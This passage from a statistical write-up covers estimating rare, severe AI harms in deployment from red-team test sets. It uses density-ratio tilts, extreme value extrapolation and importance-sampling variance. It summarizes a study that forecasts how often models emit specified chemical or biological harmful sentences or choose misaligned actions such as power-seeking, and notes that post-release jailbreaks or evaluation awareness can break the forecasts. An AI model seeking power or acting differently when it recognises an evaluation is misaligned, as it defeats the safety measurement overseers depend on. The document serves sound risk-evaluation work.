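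1/γ = 1/γ₀ − β.

With γ₀ = 1 and β = −1, this gives γ = 1/2, as in the running example. Fithian and Wager's central assumption is therefore false in that example.

The table shows how choosing the wrong tilt affects the estimates. It compares the running example with one where, above severity 10, deployment has the same tail index as the test set but half the scale. In both examples, 1% of deployment severities exceed 10. Each tilt uses only cases above t = 10, with κ = 10. The figures are what the methods would give with unlimited data.

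| Deployment tail | Quantile | True value | Tilt in log s | Bounded tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (index 1/2) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 294 |
| Running example (index 1/2) | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28,000 |
| Same index as the test set, half the scale | 1 in 10,000 | 505 | 243 | 463 |
| Same index as the test set, half the scale | 1 in a million | 50,000 | 5,900 | 46,000 |

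The bounded tilt is nearly right when the indices are equal, even though the scale is halved. But in the running example, it overestimates the one-in-a-million quantile 28-fold. When the indices are equal, the log tilt underestimates the one-in-a-million quantile by a factor of more than eight.

The developer can hardly tell the two situations apart from the deployment data. Of the 20 or so deployment cases above severity 10, the developer should expect 0.8 to exceed severity 50 in the running example and 2.2 in the other situation. Raising the threshold to 20 would reduce the bounded tilt's one-in-ten-thousand estimate in the running example from 294 to 162, but would leave only about five deployment cases for fitting the tilt. Using log s above severity 10 removes the bias in the running example but makes the estimate considerably less precise. Even with a very large test sample, a slope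 one standard error too high or too low would put the estimate at about 194 or 66.

Fithian and Wager tested smaller violations by keeping the index of the population of interest at 0.45 and varying the background's index. With a background index of 0.5 and a rule-based threshold, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.37 because two biases partly cancelled. With a background index of 0.4, it rose to 1.14, worse than Winsorization's 0.90. They conclude that the method is robust to small differences, but in the second case a difference of 0.05 nearly doubled the error in the mean, and the difference in the running example is ten times as large.

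*Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) also assumes equal tail indices for people with different characteristics, which lets it pool their extreme outcomes, but it gives treated and untreated outcomes separate indices. For AI harm, whether the test and deployment indices are equal depends on how severe cases arise. If 1% of deployment traffic came from the same distribution as the test set and the rest had a lighter tail, the ratio would level off at 0.01 and the indices would be equal. But if red-teamers are also better than ordinary users at turning a moderate harm into an extreme one, the ratio may keep falling as severity rises, and the bounded tilt would then overestimate extreme harm. The tilt would underestimate extreme harm if deployment had the heavier tail, for instance because agents there control real money and test agents do not.

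The developer could also try to estimate the form of the tilt. Fokianos and Kaimi (2006), in *On the effect of misspecifying the density ratio model*, propose placing the unknown tilt function in a family of transformations and using the data to select one. The Box–Cox family, ((s/t)^λ − 1)/λ, is a natural choice because it includes both tilts. Setting λ = −1 gives 1 − t/s, the bounded tilt with κ = t, and letting λ approach 0 gives log(s/t). With only 20 deployment cases in the tail, though, an estimate of λ would be too imprecise to decide between them. Reporting the quantile under both tilts would at least show how much it depends on the choice.

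### Fusion with computer-generated samples

The methods above need a second sample with severe cases in it. Kedem and colleagues generate one by computer instead. They start with 100 or 200 real values, all below some high level L, and want to know the share p of the population above L. Their procedure, repeated out-of-sample fusion, has four steps:

1. Draw as many uniform random numbers as there are real values, from a range that extends beyond L.
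2. Fit a density ratio model to the two samples with tilt functions s and log s, compute a 95% confidence interval for p, and keep its upper end B.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new random numbers, and sort the values of B.
4. Search the sorted list for a value close to p.

The search relies on some of the bounds lying above p and some below. It starts at the j-th smallest of N bounds, B₍ⱼ₎, and uses the formula

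P(B₍ⱼ₎ > p) = Σ C(N, k)·F(p)^k·(1 − F(p))^(N−k), summed over k from 0 to j − 1,

where F is the distribution of the bounds. It finds the smallest candidate p for which this probability is at most 0.95, moves to the bound closest to that candidate, and repeats until the position stops changing. Searches from high positions tend to move down and those from low positions up. The estimate is the value at which the direction changes.

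The published estimates can be very close to the true values, but they depend on how the search is set up. From 100 lognormal values, none above 33, the method estimated the probability of exceeding 59.75 as 0.000999, when the true value was 0.001. In five simulated examples with a true probability of 0.0001, the estimates were all between 0.000104 and 0.000105. However, the search in those five considered only candidates spaced 0.000015 apart, so the errors mostly reflect how close a candidate happened to be to the true value. The result can also depend on where the search starts. In a gamma example with a true probability of 0.001, the search ended at 0.0029 from the highest starting position and at 0.00099 from a low one.

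Kedem and colleagues also report averages over 500 different real samples, which are a better guide to accuracy. They compare fusion with a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the largest 20% of each sample.

| Samples of 100 real values | Fusion | Generalized Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|
| True probability about 0.001: average absolute error | 0.0005–0.0007 | 0.0010–0.0015 |
| Share of intervals containing the true value | 89–100% | 63–85% |
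| True probability 0.0001: average absolute error | 0.0002 | about 0.0005 |
| Share of intervals containing the true value | 95–100% | 71–72% |

Fusion did better, but its average error was half or more of the true value at 0.001 and about twice the true value at 0.0001. With 200 real values, the printed error at 0.0001 is a tenth as large, but the intervals are only about 13% shorter, so the difference may be a misprint. The competing method was also easy to beat because it had only 20 values from which to estimate a tail. Fusion's intervals have no fixed error probability because they run from the smallest to the largest of 50 estimates, and with 100 estimates they contained the true value every time.

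The method may also fail to converge when the largest real value is close to L. For a gamma sample with a maximum of 122 and L = 138, Kedem and colleagues removed the three largest values, and the search then converged to 0.0012. In a study of harm, those three values would be the most informative in the sample.

### Why generated numbers add no facts

In fusion, all the information about the population comes from the real sample. *On the Probabilities of Environmental Extremes* (2021) describes fusion as a way to get a "peek" into the region above the threshold. The generated numbers do lie in that region, but the researcher chose their distribution, which does not depend on the population.

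*Estimation of Tail Probabilities by Repeated Augmented Reality* (Kedem and Pyne, 2021) treated 7,425 radon measurements from Pennsylvania homes as a population. Two of them exceeded 200, a share of 0.00027. Kedem and Pyne drew samples of 500 and fused each with uniform random numbers up to 300, and their estimates of this share averaged 0.00026. None of the samples they report contained either of the two high measurements. If both had been 150, the same samples would have given the same estimates, but the true share would have been zero. The close agreement therefore can't show that the method detected those two homes.

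The gain in precision must come from the model. A density that differs from a uniform one by a tilt in s and log s is proportional to s^a·e^(−bs) within the range of the uniform random numbers. Fusion therefore fits a curve of this kind to the real data, and the random numbers help with the calculation. Fokianos and Qin (2008), in *A note on Monte Carlo maximization by the density ratio model*, use the density ratio model in this way to compute maximum likelihood estimates when a density's normalising constant is intractable. The fitted curve also gives no probability to values beyond the range of the random numbers. If that range ended at 200 in the running example, this cut-off alone would lower the one-in-ten-thousand quantile from 100 to about 89.

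*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a tail estimate depends on such a model. Estimating a probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the distribution, takes about 480/p cases, or 4.8 million for a probability of one in ten thousand. Knowing the right family of distributions greatly reduces this number, but the estimate is very sensitive to the family. For data with mean 10 and variance 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 is about four in a million under a normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a generalized Pareto distribution.

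Kedem and Pyne acknowledge that their tilt functions are mostly misspecified. They argue that the method can still work if some of the bounds fall on each side of p, but a user who doesn't know p can't check this. The objection does not apply to computer-generated prompts if the developer runs the model on them and scores the responses, because each response is a new observation of the model's behaviour.

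## Extrapolating beyond the worst harm observed

A weighted estimate cannot exceed the largest severity in the data, however rare the event of interest. To estimate more severe harms, the developer has to assume that the tail continues in the shape it has at lower severities. Extreme value theory gives conditions under which this assumption is reasonable. Statisticians have used the theory mostly for rainfall, insurance claims and wages, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies it to language models.

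### Continuing a heavy tail

If the distribution of the largest of n independent values, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limit as n grows, that limit belongs to a single family whose shape depends only on the tail index γ. A positive index means a heavy tail, zero means a light tail such as that of the normal distribution, and a negative index means the values have an upper bound. When γ is positive, this convergence is equivalent to a rule about quantiles: making an event x times rarer multiplies its severity by about x^γ, and the approximation becomes more accurate further out in the tail.

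The Weissman formula applies this rule. If a share π of deployment cases exceeds a threshold t, then for any smaller probability ε,

s_ε ≈ t·(π/ε)^γ.

In the running example, one case in ten thousand exceeds severity 100. A one-in-a-million event is 100 times rarer, so with γ = 0.5 its severity is 10 times higher, which gives the correct value of 1,000. A developer who used γ = 0.6 would get about 1,585. The same mistake in γ produces a larger error for rarer events.

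| Tail index used | 1 in a million | 1 in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 631 | 3,981 |
| 0.5 (true value) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,585 | 25,119 |

The usual way to estimate a positive index is the Hill estimator. If the tail above t is an exact power law, then log(S/t) has an exponential distribution with mean γ among the cases above t. The estimator is the corresponding average:

γ̂ = (1/k)·Σ log(S_i/t), summed over the k cases above t.

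The standard error of the estimated tail index γ is about γ/√k, where k is the number of cases above the threshold. With 20 deployment cases above severity 10, the standard error is 0.11. Extrapolating from severity 10 to the one-in-a-million quantile multiplies the severity by 10,000^γ, so an estimate of γ that is one standard error too high makes the estimated quantile 2.8 times too large.

Extrapolation can be much better than reading an extreme quantile directly from the data. In *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew 1,000 values from a distribution with index 1/3. The sample quantiles were strongly biased at levels that fewer than one of the 1,000 values was expected to exceed, while the Weissman formula, extrapolating from the one-in-ten quantile, was nearly unbiased. The distribution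 is very close to a power law above that quantile, which favours the formula.

### Where the tail begins

Real tails are only approximately power laws, so choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as for a tail tilt, between having too few cases and letting ordinary cases distort the estimate.

Suppose again that deployment matched the running example up to severity 10, but that its tail above 10 was shaped like the test set's. The true one-in-a-million quantile would be 100,000. With a threshold of 10, the Hill estimator averages 1, and the Weissman formula gives the correct quantile. With a threshold of 2, the estimator averages about 0.52, and the formula gives roughly 1,300. The lower threshold also looks more trustworthy, because it leaves about 500 deployment cases instead of 20 and the nominal standard error is only 0.02.

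Deuber and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against the threshold and choosing a threshold from the first region where the estimate is stable. They also advise keeping the number of cases above the threshold fairly small to limit bias. In this example, the plot could mislead a developer because the expected index rises only from about 0.50 to 0.55 as the threshold rises from 1 to 3. The most stable region therefore gives the wrong answer, while the estimates near the correct value are noisy. If a developer knows that a different kind of harm begins at some severity, such as when an agent gains access to a company account, that knowledge is a better basis for choosing a threshold than a plot.

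### Weighted Hill estimates

A test set can supply more severe cases for estimating the index, but we have to correct its tail first. Deuber and colleagues solved a similar problem when they estimated how college affects the highest wages. They weight each person by the inverse of the propensity score, the probability of the treatment that person received given background characteristics, because nobody can observe the wage a graduate would have earned without college. They apply these weights to both the threshold quantile and the Hill estimator.

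To carry the method over, treat membership of the test set as the treatment. Let c(x) again be the probability that a pooled input x came from deployment, with n test inputs and m deployment inputs. The propensity score for the test set is 1 − c(x), and the inverse weight is

1/(1 − c(x)) = 1 + (m/n)·w(x),

where w(x) is the density ratio. This weight makes the test cases represent the whole pool. To represent deployment alone, the developer multiplies it by c(x), which gives

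c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (m/n)·w(x).

These are the classifier odds from which a developer can estimate the density ratio, and the constant m/n cancels in the weighted Hill estimator,

γ̂ = Σ w_i·log(S_i/t) / Σ w_i, summed over test cases above t.

In the running example, about 200 test cases exceed severity 10. Without weights, the index estimated from them would be close to 1, and the Weissman formula would put the one-in-a-million quantile at 100,000 even if it started from the correct point. With the true weights, 2/s, the estimated index averages 0.5, which gives a quantile of 1,000. If the developer knew the weights exactly, the standard error of the index would be about 0.03, compared with 0.11 from the 20 deployment cases.

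In practice the weights are estimated, and for a tilt in log severity their slope determines the index. A slope of −0.9 instead of −1 would raise the index from 0.50 to 0.53 and the one-in-a-million quantile by about 27%, even with the same starting point at severity 10. The extrapolation therefore depends on the tilt holding at severities where neither sample has cases.

Deuber and colleagues assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes once the background characteristics are known. For a developer, this corresponds to covariate shift. They also assume that the propensity score stays between c and 1 − c for some positive constant c, so the density ratio has an upper limit and a positive lower limit. Under covariate shift, the share of deployment cases above any severity is then within constant factors of the share of test cases above it, so the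 two tails have the same index. The running example violates the second assumption because its ratio 2/s falls towards zero, so the theorems don't apply, although the weighted average still gives the right index.

Their simulations used 1,000 to 5,000 observations from three heavy-tailed models. The weighted Hill method had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. However, the rarest event they studied with 1,000 observations had a probability of about one in 1,400, so a sample would contain 0.7 such events on average. A developer estimating the one-in-a-million quantile from 2,000 cases would expect only 0.002. The theory requires the absolute value of this number's logarithm to be small compared with √k. It is 6.2, about half of √k, which would be about 12 under the threshold rule used in the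 simulations, so a developer should not rely on the theory this far out.

### Tail-calibrated estimates

The Weissman formula works only for heavy tails. Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution above the threshold instead, which gives

s_ε = t + (σ/γ)·[(π/ε)^γ − 1],

where σ is a scale parameter. The index may be positive or negative, and the formula has a limiting form for γ = 0. They put this fitted tail into a single propensity-weighted equation that covers all quantile levels, and solve the equation for the extreme quantile.

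The table compares their method with the weighted Hill method in samples of 1,000. Each range covers three simulated models, and the errors are for the difference between the treated and untreated quantiles.

| Mean squared error | Weighted Hill | Tail-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails, 1 in 200 | 56–135 | 53–102 |
| Heavy tails, about 1 in 1,400 | 1,356–4,828 | 545–1,513 |
| Light tails, about 1 in 1,400 | 0.6–245 | 0.25–10.6 |

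The advantage is small at the one-in-200 level and large at rarer levels. At the rarest level, the tail-calibrated method underestimated the difference on average in all three heavy-tailed models, while the weighted Hill method overestimated it. These are errors in a difference between two quantiles, so they don't show whether an estimate of a single quantile would be too high or too low, but a developer should check for underestimation before adopting the tail-calibrated method.

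Li and Castro-Camilo also fitted wrong models for the propensity score. The bias remained small, at 3 to 4 when the true difference was 45, but two of the three wrong models increased the mean squared error by about half, from 374 to 552 and 581. A wrong model of the inputs can therefore make the estimate less accurate, even when the tail model does most of the extrapolation.

### Adding a constant to every severity

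The Hill estimator uses ratios of severities, so it depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a company adds a fixed handling cost of 10 to every loss in the running example. Every quantile then rises by 10, so the one-in-a-hundred quantile goes from 10 to 20. But the Hill estimator above the new threshold averages 0.31 instead of 0.5. The Weissman formula then gives a one-in-a-million quantile of about 340, while the true value is 1,010.

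Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, remove this dependence in two steps. They first subtract a lower threshold from the severities before taking the ratios. They then extrapolate from the gap between two quantiles. If s_α and s_β are the quantiles at levels α and β, with α > β > ε, the estimate is

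s_ε ≈ s_α + (s_β − s_α)·[(α/ε)^γ − 1] / [(α/β)^γ − 1].

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the two quantiles in the running example are 10 and 31.6, and the formula gives 1,000. Adding the handling cost raises the result to 1,010.

In their simulations, Yu and colleagues added constants of up to 30 to the outcomes. As the constant grew, estimates from the weighted Hill method drifted and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often. The new method's estimates did not drift, and their bootstrap intervals had close to the intended coverage. However, they had a larger variance, partly because the method estimates the index from fewer cases. The new method is most useful when the zero point of the severity scale is arbitrary. Money lost has a natural zero, so a developer measuring it may prefer the ordinary Hill estimator.

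### Pooling two tail estimates

If the test and deployment tails have the same index, the developer can pool the two samples without estimating a density ratio. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, compute a Hill estimate in each sample and take a weighted average. For independent samples with the same index, the weights that minimise the variance are proportional to the number of cases above each sample's threshold. The developer then uses the pooled index in the Weissman formula to extrapolate from the deployment threshold. The test set affects only the estimated shape of the tail, because the developer estimates how often cases exceed the threshold from deployment data alone.

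If the test and deployment data shared a tail index of 0.5, pooling 200 test cases and 20 deployment cases above their thresholds would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.03. But in the running example, the index is 1 for test and 0.5 for deployment. Pooling would give an index of about 0.95 and a one-in-a-million deployment quantile of around 66,000 instead of 1,000.

Daouia and colleagues provide a test for this problem. For two independent samples, their statistic is the squared difference between the two Hill estimates divided by the sum of their estimated variances:

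Λ = (γ̂₁ − γ̂₂)² / (γ̂₁²/k₁ + γ̂₂²/k₂).

A value of Λ above 3.84 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the indices differ. With an estimate of 1 from 200 test cases and 0.5 from 20 deployment cases, Λ is about 14, so a developer using the test would usually find evidence against pooling. The test is much less likely to detect smaller differences. If the test set had an index of 0.6, the test would detect the difference only about 13% of the time, and pooling would raise the estimated one-in-a-million quantile from 1,000 to about 2,300. A nonsignificant result therefore does little to justify pooling when the deployment tail contains only 20 cases.

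Daouia and colleagues also pool the extreme quantiles themselves, using a weighted geometric mean. This requires the samples to have nearly equal extreme quantiles as well as equal indices. Samples from different branches of an insurance company might meet that condition, but a test set built to provoke harm and a deployment sample almost certainly wouldn't.

The main simulations split 1,000 observations among two to five samples, all with a tail index of 1, and estimated the one-in-a-thousand quantile. When the sample sizes were very unequal, the optimally weighted estimate had a much smaller error than a simple average and was about as accurate as a Hill estimate from the combined data. The intervals had correct coverage when extremes in different samples were unrelated. When the samples were strongly dependent, 95% intervals that were calculated from the combined data and ignored the dependence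 contained the true tail index as little as 75% of the time. Similar dependence could arise if a developer wrote test prompts by editing conversations that also appear in the deployment sample.

They then analysed 9,134 car insurance claims from five American states. The test showed no significant difference between the tail indices, and the optimally weighted intervals were about 40% shorter than those from an earlier method that discarded data to make the samples equal in size. The state with the fewest claims had 798, far more data than a developer with 20 severe deployment cases would have.

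### Using unscored deployment cases

Deployment cases with unknown severity can also improve an estimate of the tail if the developer has another measurement that tends to be extreme when severity is extreme. An automatic risk score might work if it takes little enough compute to run on every conversation. This semi-supervised method requires the cases with known severity to be a random sample of the same deployment traffic, so it supplements the scored deployment sample and does not use the test set.

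Suppose that 2,000 deployment cases have severity scores and 200,000 more have only a risk score. By chance, the scored sample may contain too few of the conversations with the highest risk scores. If high risk scores and high severities tend to occur together, its severity tail is then probably too light as well. The correction works as follows:

1. Rank the risk score of each scored case among all 202,000 cases.
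2. Convert the ranks to numbers that would have a chosen tail index g if the scored cases were perfectly representative.
3. Estimate that index from the scored cases. Since g is known, the difference between the estimate and g is due to sampling error.
4. Adjust the estimated index of severity by a multiple of this difference. The multiple depends on how strongly the two tails are related.

The tail dependence R measures the strength of the relation. It is roughly the probability that a case in the top 1% for severity is also in the top 1% for risk score, and exactly the limit of that probability as the percentage shrinks toward zero. With m scored and M unscored cases, the variance of a Hill estimate falls by a fraction of about R²·M/(m + M), if g is close to the true index. For R = 0.6 and the numbers above, the reduction is about 36%, which is equivalent to having roughly 1.5 times as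 many scored cases above the threshold.

In simulations with moderate to strong tail dependence, the adjustment has reduced the variance of the estimated index by between 10% and a little over 30%, with similar gains for extreme quantiles. Without tail dependence, it adds noise and can raise the variance by up to about 10%. It also does not correct bias from a badly chosen threshold. For AI harm, the method would be least useful if the worst cases came from conversations with low automatic risk scores.

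### Capped scores

The Hill estimator and the Weissman formula are unsuitable for a score with an upper limit. The Hill estimate is positive whenever some scores exceed the threshold, so software will report a heavy tail even for bounded scores. For a score that can't exceed 100, with a one-in-ten-thousand quantile of 90 and an estimated index of 0.1, the Weissman formula gives a one-in-a-million quantile of 143.

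A generalized Pareto tail with a negative index ends at t − σ/γ, and in principle the developer can require that point to equal the score's known maximum. This could suit a continuous score such as the repetition score that Eshra and colleagues use. Li and Castro-Camilo report small errors for a simulated model that they describe as having a negative index. But they generate it from a Weibull distribution, which in its ordinary form has no upper limit and an index of zero, so the result is weak evidence about capped scores.

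For a rubric with only a few grades, the developer can instead extrapolate the probability that each input leads to the top grade.

### Forecasting the probability of a bad output

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* takes this approach for a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't. Each query has an elicitation probability r, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the behaviour. The researchers measure r by sampling many responses or, when the behaviour is producing a specified sentence, by computing that sentence's probability from the model. Even queries that the model nearly always refuses can provide information about the risk.

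The tail quantile in their method is the elicitation probability r that only one query in n exceeds, so it does not measure severity. A forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit a behaviour 30% of the time is the same whether the behaviour is a rude remark or instructions for making a poison. To learn about severity, a developer could define the behaviour as "severity above s" and repeat the analysis for several values of s. For each s, the average elicitation probability over deployment queries is then Q(S > s).

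Since r can't exceed 1, the researchers transform it to a score with no upper limit, ψ = −log(−log r). They assume that the largest values of ψ behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the extreme value distribution with index zero. The logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is then approximately a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of r, this means that

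−log r(n) ≈ C·n^(−b),

where r(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and C and b are positive constants.

For example, suppose r(n) is one in a million at n = 100 and one in ten thousand at n = 1,000. The tenfold increase in n multiplied log r by two thirds. Under this form, each further tenfold increase does the same, so r is 0.002 at n = 10,000 and 0.017 at n = 100,000. The researchers motivate the form by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the evidence for it has to come from how accurate its forecasts are.

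### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concern instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers computed the probability that each of four models from 2024, two of them base models, would respond with a specified harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores.

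The table also includes an experiment with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use. It measured how often the prompts led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
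|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel tail did better than the log-normal fit throughout, probably because ordinary queries largely determine the log-normal fit. Its average error for the highest elicitation probability was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The typical factor fell from about 100 with 100 evaluation queries to about 22 with 1,000. Overall, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10. If that share and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute errors were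 below 0.02.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. In a safety forecast, overestimates are less dangerous than underestimates. In a later experiment on choosing between two models for automated red-teaming, the overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further.

Those tests used a specified sentence because calculating its probability takes little compute. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that sampled 100 or 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. This experiment is closer to real misuse, although a response can contain a key term without being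 useful. The number of samples also limits how small a probability the method can detect. A query with r = 0.001 produces no response containing a key term in 100 samples about 90% of the time, and its measured ψ is then minus infinity.

The longest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set contained. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would require an enormous evaluation set. Forecasting for a billion queries from an evaluation set of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of one million, compared with about 1,000 in their tests.

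### When evaluation and deployment queries differ

All these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers did not study shifts between the two, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

The effect of some shifts is easy to calculate. Suppose 1% of deployment queries resemble the evaluation queries and the other 99% never elicit the behaviour. Then the elicitation probability exceeded by one in 100,000 deployment queries is the same as that exceeded by one in 1,000 evaluation queries. In the numerical example above, this probability would be 0.0001, so a forecast of 0.017, not adjusted for the shift, would be about 170 times too high.

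A developer could correct for such a shift by weighting each evaluation query by its density ratio w(x), computing the weighted share of queries above each value of ψ, and fitting the line to those shares. The covariate shift assumption is more plausible here than for a single scored response, because r accounts for the randomness in the model's replies. The assumption still fails if the model recognises the evaluation or has different tools in deployment. Weighting would also make the fit less stable, because the fit uses only ten queries and one or two could have most of the total weight.

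Reweighting cannot represent attacks that no evaluation query resembles. If users find a new kind of jailbreak after release, the largest elicitation probabilities may rise faster with n than the fitted line, and the forecast would be too low, with an error that grows with the scale of deployment. The researchers suggest updating the forecast during deployment with the highest elicitation probabilities in recent traffic. This would shorten the extrapolation and make the evaluation queries more like current use, but the developer would have to sample repeatedly from real users' queries to measure r.

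## Standard errors and the sample sizes needed

In the running example, weighting lets the developer use about twenty severe test cases, while the deployment sample usually has no severe cases. The precision of the estimate depends on how many severe cases there are and how unequal their weights are.

### The variance of a weighted tail probability

Suppose first that the developer knows the density ratio w exactly. The estimated share of deployment cases above severity s is then

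ε̂ = (1/n) · Σ w_i · 1{S_i > s},

summed over the n test cases. The terms are independent, and each has mean ε, the true share. The variance of one term is the mean of its square minus ε², so

Var(ε̂) = (E_P[w² · 1{S > s}] − ε²) / n.

*Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (Hult and Svensson, 2009) derives this formula for heavy-tailed financial losses. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to the usual ε(1 − ε)/n.

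As with pooled estimates, dividing an error in the share by the density at the quantile gives the error in the quantile, so

standard error of the quantile ≈ standard error of ε̂ / q(s_ε).

Hult and Svensson prove that this holds in large samples if the density is continuous and positive around the quantile and the mean of w² · 1{S > s} is finite for some s just below the quantile. For a power-law tail, the density at the quantile is ε/(γ·s_ε), so the relative standard error of the quantile is γ times that of the tail probability.

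In the running example, w² times the test density is 4/s⁴. Its integral above s is 4/(3s³), which is 0.00000133 at severity 100. Subtracting ε², dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.000026, or 26% of the true share.

| | 2,000 deployment cases alone | 2,000 test cases, ratio known | Both samples, tilt estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of the share above 100 | 224% | 26% | 36% |
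| Standard error of the one-in-ten-thousand quantile (true value 100) | 112 | 13 | 18 |
| Directly scored deployment cases with the same precision | 2,000 | 151,000 | 77,000 |
| Relative standard error of the share above 1,000 | 2,236% | 82% | 90% |

The third row divides ε(1 − ε) by the variance of each estimate. A normal approximation fails when the expected number of severe cases is 0.2, so the standard error of 112 for a quantile of 100 shows only that the deployment sample can't estimate that quantile.

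### What estimating the ratio adds

The last column uses the variance formula that Chen and Liu derived for pooled samples. Its estimates are less precise than those in the middle column, even though they use twice as many scored cases, because the developer now has to estimate the slope of the tilt.

With 2,000 cases in each sample, the slope has a standard error of about 0.057. Raising the slope by δ multiplies the estimated share above s by s^δ, so a slope one standard error too high raises the share above 100 by about 30%, and one too low reduces it by about 23%. Having only twenty severe test cases adds a sampling error of about the same size, and the two together give the 36%. Both errors grow at higher severities, but the shortage of severe cases matters more. At severity 1,000, the developer expects only two test cases, and estimating the slope raises the relative standard error only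 from 82% to 90%.

The same formulas give the number of scored cases needed for a standard error of 10% of the quantile:

| Scored cases needed | One in ten thousand | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment cases only | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Test cases only, ratio known | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Equal numbers of both, tilt estimated | 13,000 | 81,000 |

Direct sampling needs a hundred times more data when the event is a hundred times rarer. With a known ratio, the running example needs only ten times more, because severe cases are much more common in the test set. But these figures assume the tilt is exactly right, and a wrong tilt could cause an error much larger than any standard error here.

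They also assume that the cases are independent. If the twenty severe test cases were variants of five jailbreaks, the developer would have closer to five independent observations, and the relative standard error would be at least 45%.

### Why the usual effective sample size misleads

Software for weighted samples often reports the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the running example the mean of w² is 4/3, so the effective sample size is about 1,500. A developer who relied on it would think the weighted test set slightly less informative than 2,000 deployment cases and estimate the relative standard error at severity 100 as 258%, ten times the correct figure.

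The effective sample size is properly a ratio of variances, and it depends on what the developer is estimating. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that the approximations used to derive the usual formula remove this dependence. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) also defines it for a specific quantity. The correct effective sample size is 1,500 for the deployment median, estimated with normalised weights, and 151,000 for the share above 100. The usual formula cannot give 151,000 because its value always lies between 1 and n.

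A simple remedy is to apply the formula only to the test cases above s, since these are the relevant ones. For severity 100, the roughly 20 cases have an effective number of 15, so the formula gives 1/√15, or about 26%. This is still an estimate from a handful of cases.

### When the test set is milder than deployment

Now swap the two populations, so that the test density is 2/s³ and the deployment density is 1/s². This could happen if test agents handled small sums of play money and deployed agents had access to company accounts. The weight is now s/2, which has no upper limit, and

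E_P[w² · 1{S > s}] = ∫ (t²/4)·(2/t³) dt = ½ ∫ dt/t, from s to infinity.

This integral is infinite for every s, so the weighted estimate has infinite variance. Overlap still holds and the estimate is still correct on average, but many estimates are too low and a few are far too high. One deployment case in a hundred exceeds severity 100, but a sample of 2,000 test cases contains only 0.2 such cases on average. About 82% of samples contain none, which makes the estimated share zero. If a sample contains exactly one, its severity is typically about 141 and its weight about 71, so the estimated share is 3.5% instead of 1%.

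The usual effective sample size would typically be around 850 here, which looks adequate even though the variance is infinite. Elvira and colleagues consider this inability to detect infinite variance a major defect. For two power-law tails, the variance is finite only if the deployment tail index is less than twice the test index. The test tail can therefore be somewhat lighter than the deployment tail, but in this example its index is exactly half as large, which is too small.

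A more useful diagnostic fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. According to *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), an estimated shape parameter above 0.5 indicates infinite variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends a warning when the estimate is above 0.7. In the swapped example the true shape is 0.5, so the estimate could fall on either side of 0.5 and would usually be too low to trigger the warning.

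Including deployment cases in the scored data removes the infinite variance, because each weight is then a relative ratio with an upper limit, which is 2 when the two samples are the same size. But the severe cases then come almost entirely from the deployment half, so the milder test set adds little.

### The bias from flattened weights

Another way to control large weights is to flatten them by replacing w with w^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every test case counts equally, and at λ = 1 the correction is applied in full. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average predictions over several values of λ instead of choosing one. They aim to reduce the average squared error of predictions, which can fall when a large cut in variance outweighs a little added bias.

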